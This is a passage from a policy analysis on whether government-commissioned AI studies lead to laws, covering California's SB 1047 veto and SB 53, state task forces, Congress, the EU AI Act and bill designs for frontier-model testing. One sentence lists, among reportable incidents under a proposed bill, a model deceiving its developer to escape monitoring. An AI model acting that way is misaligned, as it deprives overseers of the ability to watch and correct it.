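Public inquiries in Britain have a weaker record. Ministers usually set them up after a disaster or scandal, so they resemble Tama's crisis commissions. But in 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the implementation of their findings "patchy". In the institute's later report, *Public inquiries*, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) write that inquiries are taking longer, costing more and too often failing to deliver meaningful change.

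Parliamentary select committees followed up only six of 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017 to see what had happened to the recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*. This 9%, the institute's best-known figure, is the share of inquiries that Parliament checked on, though it can be mistaken for an implementation rate.

### Comparing the counts

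Two more counts add to the comparison. Tama summarises Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study of 99 American presidential commissions. The Data Foundation's *5 Years of Evidence Commission* follows up on a 2017 commission on how the American government uses data.

| What was counted | Definition of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations of executive-branch panels after a crisis (Tama) | Government adopts them within two years | About half |
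| Recommendations of panels without a crisis (Tama) | Government fully adopts them | About 31% |
| 99 presidential commissions (Wolanin) | Government acts on at least one important recommendation | About half |
| 82 Solarium recommendations (Ma and Montgomery) | Law, order or other definitive action still in effect in 2025 | 35% |
| The same 82 recommendations (Ma and Montgomery) | As above, or partly or nearly there | 70% |
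| 262 reports (Law Commission) | Government implements any part, or has begun to | 65% |
| 22 recommendations on government data (Data Foundation) | Some action within five years | Most |

None of these rates measures how often studies lead to binding rules on an industry. Many of the Solarium recommendations and many of the reforms in Tama's data reorganised or funded federal agencies. The Law Commission's work does become binding law, but much of it modernises old rules that few people defend. The rate is probably lower than the table suggests for new duties that powerful companies oppose.

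One reason to expect this, according to Tama, is that changes to national security agencies are easier to pass because they rarely affect most Americans directly. The 2010 fiscal commission proposed spending cuts and tax increases that would have affected nearly everyone, and Congress did not adopt its plan. An AI testing law would cost most voters little but would greatly affect a few very rich companies.

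### Experiments with mayors, cities and Congress

Experiments can show whether research changes what officials do, because the researchers choose at random who receives it. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs once they knew the results.

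In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, these mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters, an increase of about a third. This is strong evidence that a lack of information had kept some municipalities from sending them. But most of the mayors who heard the evidence still didn't act on it, even though the letters were cheap and had few opponents.

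*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to their own letters, emails and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in 27% of cases. Some of the trials had found little benefit, so the cities had no reason to adopt every change. Surprisingly, though, the strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted.

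The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the message. Cities adopted about 67% of the changes to existing messages and 12% of the new messages. Someone sends an existing letter every year, so an improved version goes out unless somebody changes it back. For a new letter, the city has to find a budget and put a member of staff in charge.

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues tested a programme that trained researchers and put them in touch with US congressional offices that wanted help on child and family policy. They randomly assigned 96 offices and 226 researchers to take part or to serve as a comparison group. Afterwards, the participating offices placed more value on research for understanding issues and introduced more legislation that drew on it. The experiment didn't show that more of these bills became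 law. Most bills in Congress fail, and a member can cite research in a bill purely to make it look better.

A mayor can order reminder letters without persuading a legislature or defeating a lobby, whereas a national testing law needs a majority in each chamber, agreement on which agency is in charge and, in the US Senate, usually 60 votes. The Brazilian result therefore applies best to small decisions that one official controls, such as whether a state's technology office asks for test results before buying an AI system. It is poor evidence about Congress, where several of the people blocking a testing law in 2026 already knew the arguments for it.

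The finding about American cities may apply more widely, because inertia affects all large organisations. If so, governments are more likely to adopt a study body's recommendation when it changes something they already do. Adding a test to CAISI's existing agreements would be easier than creating a licensing agency. However, this is only an analogy, and a licensing agency might do far more good if it were created.

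### Why an enactment rate doesn't measure influence

Governments choose which problems to study for different reasons. Sometimes they intend to legislate and need the details. California's governor, for example, asked for a report on frontier AI while promising to keep working on a law, and the state passed S.B. 53 three months after the report. At other times governments want to avoid a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* records the concern that Congress creates commissions to avoid making difficult decisions itself.

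An invented example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose a legislature is considering 100 possible laws. Fifty have broad support, and each would have a 60% chance of passing without a study. The other 50 face strong opposition, and each would have a 10% chance. A study raises the chance by 10 percentage points in either case, and the legislature commissions 50 studies.

| | 40 of the 50 studies on popular laws | 40 of the 50 studies on opposed laws |
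|---|---|---|
| Laws passed after a study | 60% | 30% |
| Laws passed without one | 20% | 50% |
| Apparent effect of a study | +40 points | −20 points |
| True effect of a study | +10 points | +10 points |

In the left-hand column, studies look four times as powerful as they are. In the right-hand column they appear to do harm. The general rule is

apparent effect = true effect + the difference that would have existed anyway

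The last term is 30 points in the left column and minus 30 in the right. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody sees what a legislature would have done without the study it commissioned.

Commissions also choose what to recommend. A Solarium director told FDD that "every recommendation was created with political compromise in mind". This is sensible if the aim is to pass laws, but a commission can also raise its adoption rate by leaving out difficult proposals. Some recommendations repeat ideas that were already popular. Tama found that other people had proposed most recommendations first, although a commission's support could still give an old idea the backing it needed.

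Tama's work handles the problem better than a raw rate does. He controls statistically for several differences between commissions, and in his case studies he asks officials what would have happened without the commission. Neither method fully separates a commission's influence from that of the crisis before it. Angry voters might have forced some reform anyway, and the commission may mainly have decided what kind.

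A better comparison would be between legislatures that were equally likely to commission a study, only some of which did. Bills to create AI task forces sometimes pass or fail by a few votes, or expire because a session ends. Researchers could compare what those states did about AI over the next few years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the enactment rate from 20% to 30%, they would need about 290 cases with a study and 290 without. Since there are only 50 states, they would have to combine many subjects and years.

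A commission could also run an experiment, drafting bills for a random half of its less urgent recommendations and comparing how the two halves fared. With 82 recommendations, it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, but several commissions could pool their results.

The easiest way to improve the evidence would be for officials to record, before a study begins, how likely they think a law is to pass without it. Their estimates would be rough, and some officials would adjust theirs to look open-minded. Even so, a law that passed after its sponsors had privately given it a one-in-ten chance would be better evidence of a study's influence than a law they had expected to pass anyway.

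### Features linked to uptake

The evidence is strongest for the effect of a crisis. Tama found the link across 51 commissions, after allowing for other differences between them, and his case studies show how it worked. But this evidence comes from one country and one field, and British inquiries often follow disasters without changing much. Governments can't choose when a crisis happens, but they can have a proposal ready. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on the United States and proposed a homeland security agency. Hardly anyone paid attention until the attacks that September. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and a congressional aide told Tama that without the commission there would have been no department.

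There is good anecdotal evidence that drafting legislation helps recommendations become law. The Solarium Commission turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft bills, and 22 of its provisions became law in the annual defence act nine months after its report. Its staff think the drafts were a major reason. But the staff may have put the most effort into proposals they already expected to pass, and the pandemic had disrupted the lobbying that usually competes for space in the act. A useful first check would have been to compare the 54 recommendations that had draft bills with the 28 that didn't, but FDD doesn't do this. The Law Commission also usually attaches a draft bill, though it has several other advantages.

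Commissions seem to benefit from having members who can sponsor a bill and push it through Congress. One Solarium participant said that having sitting subcommittee chairmen was "the big difference". Hart-Rudman at first had no such sponsor, but Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the relevant committee, took up its main proposal after the attacks. The 2010 fiscal commission is an important exception. Twelve of its 18 members sat in Congress, but only 11 of the 18 supported the final plan. Tama thinks respected former members of Congress would have served better, because they had less reason to follow their parties. Sitting legislators are probably more useful on subjects where the parties haven't yet taken sides. In the United States that is still partly true of AI testing, but much less true of whether federal law should override state law.

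The case for requiring governments to respond to recommendations rests more on common sense than on data. In 2024 the Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee complained that the British government didn't have to act on an inquiry's recommendations or even explain why it rejected them. The Law Commission has more protection, because since 2009 the Lord Chancellor has had to tell Parliament each year what the government has done about its reports. The tenth of these accounts, the UK Government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations*, also has to cover decisions not to act. This duty makes a failure to respond easier to notice, but nobody has shown that it raised the implementation rate, and 19 reports were still waiting for a government response in March 2026.

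There is somewhat better evidence that following up after a report helps. Tama found that successful commissions usually kept campaigning after reporting. Members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money to do so and published report cards on the government's progress. Harold Brown, who led a less successful commission on intelligence, admitted, "We didn't make a big push." The link may partly run the other way, since a commission with popular ideas will find it easier to raise money and get attention.

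Britain may soon have better data on this. Dixon (2026), a minister writing to the London Assembly, says the government launched public dashboards in July 2025 to track inquiry recommendations. They will cover all inquiries from 2024 onwards and be updated every quarter. A legislature can also require follow-up, as Congress did when it told the Solarium Commission to review progress every year. Those reviews showed that ten of the commission's gains had disappeared, which few people outside the agencies would otherwise have known.

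## What became of the AI studies governments commissioned

Several governments have now both commissioned a study of AI and passed laws about it, so the advice can be compared with the laws. California's case is the most relevant to the choice between requiring tests and commissioning a study, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a testing bill and commissioned a study on the same day.

### The testing bill Newsom vetoed

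Senator Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100m to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the bill's successor, describes what S.B. 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm or materially help someone else to cause it, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. Releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been illegal.

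An outside auditor would have checked that the developer complied. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train such a model. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

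The bill would have required testing and limited what a developer could do after a bad result, and the attorney general could have gone to court to enforce it. It was not a licensing scheme, because no official would have had to approve a release. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models according to their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while large models would face strict standards even for trivial tasks. He also complained that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities had informed the bill. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he said California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

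A study could supply the evidence Newsom wanted, but he and the legislature had less need of one to decide whether to regulate models by size or by use, which they could have settled by negotiating.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), three groups that supported the bill (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

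### How the working group did its study

*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named the leaders of the study: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Fortune (2024) reported that Li, whose AI start-up had raised $230m, had vocally opposed S.B. 1047. Her opposition was a reason to wonder how open the group would be to strict rules, though its report later defended outside evaluation, which the bill had included.

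The three leaders and about 20 other researchers wrote the report. Unlike most of the state task forces described earlier, the group had no seats for legislators, trade associations or unions. Bommasani and colleagues drew on published research, the safety reports that AI companies release with their models, and the history of other industries. They concluded from the tobacco industry's history that companies can suppress research the public needs, and from the oil industry's that companies may know more about a danger than they tell governments. They used seat belts, which the United States has required in new cars since 1968, to show that a safety rule doesn't have to make a product less useful.

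Some readers of the draft thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, because AI companies already publish a good deal about safety. The final report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. But the objection also reveals a limit of the study, which got its best evidence about dangerous capabilities from what companies had chosen to disclose. For example, OpenAI stated in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This reliance on companies may be one reason so much of the group's advice was about getting them to disclose more.

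The group published its draft on 18 March 2025. Two dozen outside experts reviewed it, and more than 60 people and organisations sent comments, with academia, business and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. The final version, published on 17 June, added several paragraphs on biological weapons and loss of control because the evidence on them had grown since the draft.

The report contains little trajectory analysis. It says that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there is some evidence for each view. It relies instead on the broader standard of evidence described earlier, so it deals with Newsom's complaint about missing evidence mainly by changing how much evidence a government should need. It points out, for example, that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive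 harm.

### From the report to S.B. 53

Wiener had already started on a new bill, S.B. 53. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the state Senate passed an earlier version of it 37 to 0 in May 2025. That version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both of which had been in S.B. 1047.

After the final report appeared, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans, report on each new model and report serious incidents. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), compares the bill with the report point by point. It describes several other amendments as carrying out the group's advice, including the audit requirement that Wiener later dropped. On 5 September the Assembly amended the bill again, so heavily that the committee had to hold another hearing, according to its chair in CalMatters'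 transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

The next table compares the report's main advice with the law. Sorting the results takes some judgement because the report often describes a measure as something policymakers could consider.

| What the report advised | What S.B. 53 does | Result |
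|---|---|---|
| Make companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Adopted |
| Make companies disclose how they protect model weights | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
| Require developers to report serious incidents, and let users report them | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public can also report | Adopted |
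| Oversee models in use inside the company | Large developers send confidential risk summaries to the state's emergency office, normally every three months | Adopted |
| Disclose how much access and independence outside evaluators had | Developers disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators took part | Weakened |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that may not break a law | Covers employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors | Weakened |
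| Avoid relying on compute alone or on general measures of company size, and keep thresholds easy to change | Uses compute, plus $500m in revenue for the main duties; a state department can only recommend changes | Weakened |
| Have independent evaluators verify companies' claims | Leaves this to the developer | Absent |
| Protect outside researchers who test models from bans and lawsuits | Nothing | Absent |
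| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the models | Nothing, though a 2024 California law covers some training data | Absent |

S.B. 53 requires a developer to have a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and to follow that framework. The law doesn't directly require any tests, but a developer that promises in its framework to run one can face a penalty of up to $1m for not running it. The developer can weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The committee called this approach "very light-touch" in its September analysis.

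The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. The report had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that minor reports wouldn't overwhelm officials. Under the September amendments, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A state trying to prevent an attack would want to know about the theft before the stolen model is used.

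Newsom had vetoed S.B. 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, and the report warned that general measures of company size could miss small developers of dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek. S.B. 53 nevertheless kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the report's warning in a letter asking for changes. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that in 2024 he had objected more to the weight of S.B. 1047's duties than to how it determined which models to cover.

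### Whether the report made the law possible or marked a retreat

Nearly everyone involved has linked the law to the report. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* describes S.B. 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for convening the group, and the three leaders say the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Both politicians had reasons to emphasise the connection, since Newsom had a veto to justify and Wiener needed a signature. The leaders and the committee worded it more cautiously. The committee's staff wrote in July that the bill included "major provisions and recommendations" from the report, but in September only that it included "some".

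The timing of events is better evidence of influence. Wiener added the main disclosure duties within weeks of the final report. In *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though potentially catastrophic. By July, the committee was quoting warnings from Google and OpenAI that it had found in the final report, and arguing that the bill's aims required outside verification.

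The report also helped Wiener politically. In testimony transcribed by CalMatters, he reminded the committee that Newsom had accepted that the risks S.B. 1047 addressed were real and had then convened the group. A governor can still veto a bill based on expert advice he asked for, but the veto would be harder to explain. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure to follow the group's "trust but verify" approach.

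People who see a retreat can point out that S.B. 53 omits S.B. 1047's duty to assess a model before release, its ban on releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its audits. The maximum penalties are also lower. For a model that cost $1bn in computing power, S.B. 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100m for a first offence that caused harm, while S.B. 53 allows at most $1m per violation.

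The report is partly responsible for this. It didn't call for a ban on releasing dangerous models or for a shutdown requirement, and its emphasis on transparency made a disclosure law look like the natural result. Anthropic's letter contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the old one. But the report wasn't the reason the audits were lost. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" and pushed the bill towards stricter rules on that point, which the legislature removed after industry objections.

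Which view is right depends on what California would have done without the study. S.B. 1047 isn't a realistic alternative, because Newsom vetoed it and the legislature hasn't overridden a veto in more than four decades. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute would probably have become law in 2025 anyway, given the unanimous Senate vote. Some duty to publish safety plans was also fairly likely, because leading companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish them, and Anthropic proposed making this a legal duty in July 2025.

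The report therefore probably made the law broader and easier to sign, without being the only reason California had one. California retreated from testing with the veto, nearly nine months before the report came out. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had condemned the veto, seem to have reached a similar view of their options, since they later co-sponsored S.B. 53. Their support shows that they preferred the bill to nothing, but not whether they thought it was enough.

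### Washington's eleven recommendations

Washington State's task force studied a much broader subject. Its subcommittees held more than 75 meetings, and it sent its draft recommendations to more than 300 interested people and groups. The task force made eleven recommendations over two years, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Legislators had introduced bills on eight of them and enacted four, in whole or in part, by the final report in mid-2026.

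The four laws regulate companion chatbots, increase transparency in how health insurers decide whether to approve treatment in advance, require the police to disclose their use of AI, and strengthen enforcement against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. None requires anyone to test a frontier model, even though the legislature had asked the task force to propose guidelines for security testing before release.

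Four out of eleven is 36%, a little above Tama's average for commissions without a crisis. But the four include at least one law that the task force's recommendation can hardly have caused. The members voted to recommend regulating companion chatbots at their last meeting, on 24 April 2026, after Washington's regular legislative session had ended in March. Without that recommendation, the count is three out of ten. The task force may still have influenced the chatbot law informally, since its members had been discussing AI with legislators for two years.

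Washington would probably have passed some of these laws without a study, though perhaps later or in a different form. California had passed laws in all four areas by October 2025, even though its working group had concentrated on frontier models. Companion chatbots used by teenagers and software used to deny medical treatment attract legislators' attention without much help from experts. The task force's work may have mattered most for less prominent subjects, such as the disclosure rule for the police.

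### Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed its law first and commissioned the study afterwards. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an act requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. He said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The legislature also created a task force to recommend changes.

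The task force reported in February 2025. It sorted the possible changes by how much its members agreed on them, which showed legislators where a compromise was possible. A bill to amend the act still failed that May. In a special session in August, legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026, largely because they still couldn't agree on what to change. The task force had described this disagreement accurately but couldn't end it. The governor and many companies were asking for more time, so legislators would probably have postponed the act even without a task force.

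Colorado's sequence has the advantage of giving companies a reason to negotiate, because a law was already on the books and would have taken effect if legislators did nothing. In California, developers would have had no new duties if legislators had not acted after the veto.

Texas created an AI advisory council in 2023 to study how state agencies used AI, and asked it to report by December 2024. Giovanni Capriglione, the state representative who co-chaired the council, then introduced a bill much like Colorado's law, which would have placed broad duties on private companies. After strong opposition, he replaced it with a narrower bill, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025.

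The Texas act bans a few intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. It also limits what government agencies may do with AI, lets companies try out new systems under relaxed rules, and sets up another advisory council. Only the parts about government agencies follow closely from the original council's task. Capriglione was already interested in AI legislation, so Texas might well have passed a similar act without the council. But leading the council gave him expertise and gave his colleagues a reason to listen to him.

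### Two studies for Congress

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission recommended increasing spending on non-military AI research to $32bn a year by 2026, creating new offices and training programmes, and supporting American chip factories. Congress put many of the commission's proposals into the annual defence acts, some before the final report, because the commission had sent recommendations as it worked.

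These measures mostly gave money and instructions to government agencies, the kind of change that national security commissions have found easiest to achieve. They didn't require AI companies to test their products. The commission's influence is also hard to separate from that of other events. Congress approved about $52bn for the chip industry in 2022, as the commission had wanted, but a worldwide chip shortage and rivalry with China had already created strong support for the spending.

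The House of Representatives' AI task force, which had 12 members from each party, published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024. It advised Congress to proceed step by step and sector by sector. Almost two years later, Congress hasn't passed a law on testing frontier models. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The task force had raised concerns about fake images, but senators had introduced the bill six months before its report, so the law isn't good evidence of the task force's influence.

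The task force's recommendations were also too general to produce a law quickly. Advice to consider a problem sector by sector, for instance, left most of the drafting still to do. The task force's leaders later sponsored the more specific bills described earlier, so its work may still have influence in the new Congress.

### The European expert group

The European Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018 to advise it on AI. In April 2019 they published ethical guidelines built around seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, transparency and accountability. Two months later they recommended a risk-based approach to regulation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024.

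Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, accused it of "ethics washing". He complained that companies had too much influence and that the group had removed the "red lines" he had helped draft, which would have ruled out some uses of AI. His criticism of the guidelines was fair, since they were voluntary, but the AI Act later banned several uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

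Several of the seven requirements reappear as binding duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care. According to the committee's May background paper, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system. It must manage risks, use good data, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. For some systems, an outside body must take part. This is the closest any of these studies came to producing a compulsory check before release. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying these duties.

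EU legislators added the Act's rules for frontier models during negotiations, after the expert group had finished its work and ChatGPT had shown how widely people would use general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal had no separate duties for such models. An AI law was probably coming in any case, because Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2019 while seeking the Commission's presidency. The experts seem to have influenced what the law requires of high-risk systems more than whether there would be a law.

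### Comparing the cases

| Study | Time from report to law | Kind of rule | Closeness to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California working group | Three months | Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Close on disclosure, but without outside evaluation |
| Washington task force | Within 18 months of its first report | Rules for particular uses of AI | Four of eleven recommendations, in whole or part |
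| Colorado task force | Law came first | Duty to prevent discrimination, postponed in 2025 | Legislators had not agreed on its changes by August 2025 |
| Texas advisory council | About six months | Bans on a few uses and limits on state agencies | Loose, except for state agencies |
| National Security Commission on AI | Some laws came before the final report | Money and duties for government agencies | Close on many proposals |
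| House task force | No frontier AI law after almost two years | None | Too general to judge |
| European expert group | About five years | Duties that depend on the risk | Close for high-risk systems |

Laws followed studies fastest where the bill's sponsor was already working on the issue when the study ended. Wiener had a bill halfway through the legislature, and Capriglione had helped lead the study. The EU took much longer, but its rules were the most demanding and covered 27 countries. Speed is therefore a poor measure of success, and a short delay between a report and a law may only mean that legislators had mostly decided what to do before the report came out.

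In none of the seven cases did a study's advice lead to a law requiring tests of frontier models before release. This doesn't show that studies can't lead to such a law. If one in five did, seven studies would still produce none about 21% of the time. Only one or two of the cases are really relevant, because only California's group concentrated on frontier models and only Washington's legislature explicitly asked for testing guidelines.

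These studies are also well known, so the selection problem described earlier applies to them too. The closest thing to a comparison is New York, which passed the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had vetoed a temporary AI commission. New York seems to have reached much the same result as California without commissioning a study, but it may have benefited from California's report, because Hochul's changes to the act followed S.B. 53.

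## Joining a study to a testing requirement

A study may never lead to a law, and a testing requirement can produce results that nobody uses to decide what the law should be. A legislature can combine the two in one statute, so that the tests supply evidence and somebody has to act on it by a fixed date.

### A light duty with a study to refine it

A government can require developers to give testers access and report incidents, without setting a pass mark, while a study body works out which results should stop a release. The government can then gather evidence during the study without writing an immature test into law. The study body also gets better evidence than Kentucky's task force, which relied on whoever came to testify. But the statute must give the body a right to see the developers' results, or the agency that collects them may not share them.

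The main danger is that the light duty becomes permanent. Companies that have adapted to it have little reason to want a stricter one, and legislators can say they have already dealt with the problem. A guaranteed vote on the study's recommendations would make them harder to forget.

### A study that triggers a duty

A trigger clause brings a duty into force when an official makes a specified finding or a set date passes. It guards against a report that nobody acts on. In the earlier worked example, waiting for a study was much riskier if the legislature acted on only half of the alarming reports. A working trigger would remove most of that risk.

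American environmental law shows how much the wording matters. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to study mercury and other hazardous pollution from power stations within three years, and to regulate it if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The agency delivered its main study in 1998 and found in 2000 that regulation met this standard. It reversed that finding in 2005, lost in court, and issued a rule only in 2011. The law left the finding to the agency's judgement and set no consequence for delay.

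A 1984 law on hazardous waste used a much stronger trigger. The EPA had to set treatment standards for waste before companies could bury it, and if the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, burying the remaining types would become illegal. Companies that might have tried to delay the standards now needed them, and the agency finished the standards that month.

A study's recommendations can also take effect by default. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, a commission listed military bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole, which it never did. Members of Congress broadly agreed that some bases had to close and mainly wanted to avoid choosing them, so the method would probably work less well where legislators disagree about whether to regulate.

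An AI law might require outside testing of hospital software agents once a model has taken over a comparable network in a government test, or after 18 months if nobody has run that test. The deadline stops an agency from avoiding the requirement by never running the test. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty begins only when the first licensed verifier is available, and it has no fallback date.

A federal trigger should also leave the finding to an executive official, although a study body that answers to Congress can supply the evidence. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the head of Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), determined automatic budget cuts. The Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

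### A temporary mandate

A temporary mandate expires unless the legislature renews it, and before the expiry date the government has to report what it has learned. This guards against a wasteful law staying in force because nobody repeals it. In the worked example, an immediate mandate was justified only if the chance of real danger was at least 13%, and the possibility of a wasteful law staying in force raised that threshold to 37%. An expiry date would bring the threshold back towards 13%, provided legislators would renew a useful mandate.

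A study ordered alongside a testing requirement may not reach firm conclusions by its deadline. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the effects within 30 months. The researchers found that too little time had passed for firm conclusions, and the ban lapsed in 2004. A law meant to prevent rare disasters could easily end the same way, because a few years without a disaster is weak evidence that the law worked.

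An expiring law is easier to renew when the affected industry wants it. Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 and had extended it four times by 2019, with strong support from insurers and property companies. AI developers, however, would often gain if a testing mandate lapsed. A drafter could give them a reason to support renewal by adding a benefit, such as protection from differing state rules, that expires on the same day as the mandate.

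### What the two bills would let the government learn

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, is a temporary mandate of this kind. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up its testing programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. The plan would have to include recommendations for standards, certification and licensing rules, along with the money or new offices they would need, and the department would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

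That leaves about nine months of testing before the first plan. If developers kept releasing six models every three months, the department could test about 18. Standardised tests on all of them would show how capabilities were changing and how developers compared. No American agency can now require such tests.

As in the worked example, the department would learn little about how many models are dangerous by counting those it flagged. Even over the programme's whole life, it would test about 160 models and flag roughly ten if 2% were dangerous, or eight if 0.1% were. It would also have to find out what happened after release.

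The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the department no standing system for collecting reports of harmful events. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, says testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and wants lawmakers to add such reports. Leaving them out wastes an unusual opportunity to check whether test results predict harm. Under the bill, a developer that took part in testing could release a model despite bad results, so the department could compare those results with later incidents. If bad results blocked release, nobody would see what the model would have done, and some mistaken decisions would go unnoticed.

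The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, is stronger on incident reporting than on comparable test results. Developers would report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Incidents would include the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Congress would receive an anonymised summary every year from 2028. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so results from different verifiers might not be comparable.

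| What the government might want to know | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| How do developers' models compare? | Standardised tests would show this | Only if verifiers use similar methods |
| What goes wrong after release? | No standing incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| What happens inside the company? | Only what the department asks for | Continuing verification and regular risk summaries |
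| Are there enough independent testers? | No required review | Yearly GAO report |
| Are models below the compute threshold dangerous? | Not covered | Not covered |

Both bills allow their rules to be revised, but neither handles the compute threshold well. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would review its rules for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years. It would have to set thresholds that cover the developers who pose a catastrophic risk and account for better training methods, but it could only raise them.

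Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, wants the department to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He would also have the bill cover any model that scores high enough on a set of official benchmarks. The bill allows a lower threshold, but only after Congress passes a joint resolution approving the new definition. Letting the regulator change the threshold by rule would be faster, and Congress could still overturn the change by joint resolution.

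The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has two other gaps. It provides no money, so the department might have to take staff from other work to meet the 90-day deadline. It also ends the programme after seven years but keeps the separate ban on releasing a model if its developer hasn't taken part. A court would probably not require companies to join a programme that no longer existed, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

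### Lessons from chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows what can happen over decades when a regulator needs evidence of danger before it can require tests. The EPA generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people might be exposed. It also had to write a formal rule each time. Companies did not have to test new chemicals before submitting them for review, so the EPA often had to judge a new chemical by its resemblance to a better-known one. GAO concluded in 2005 that the reviews therefore gave limited assurance of safety.

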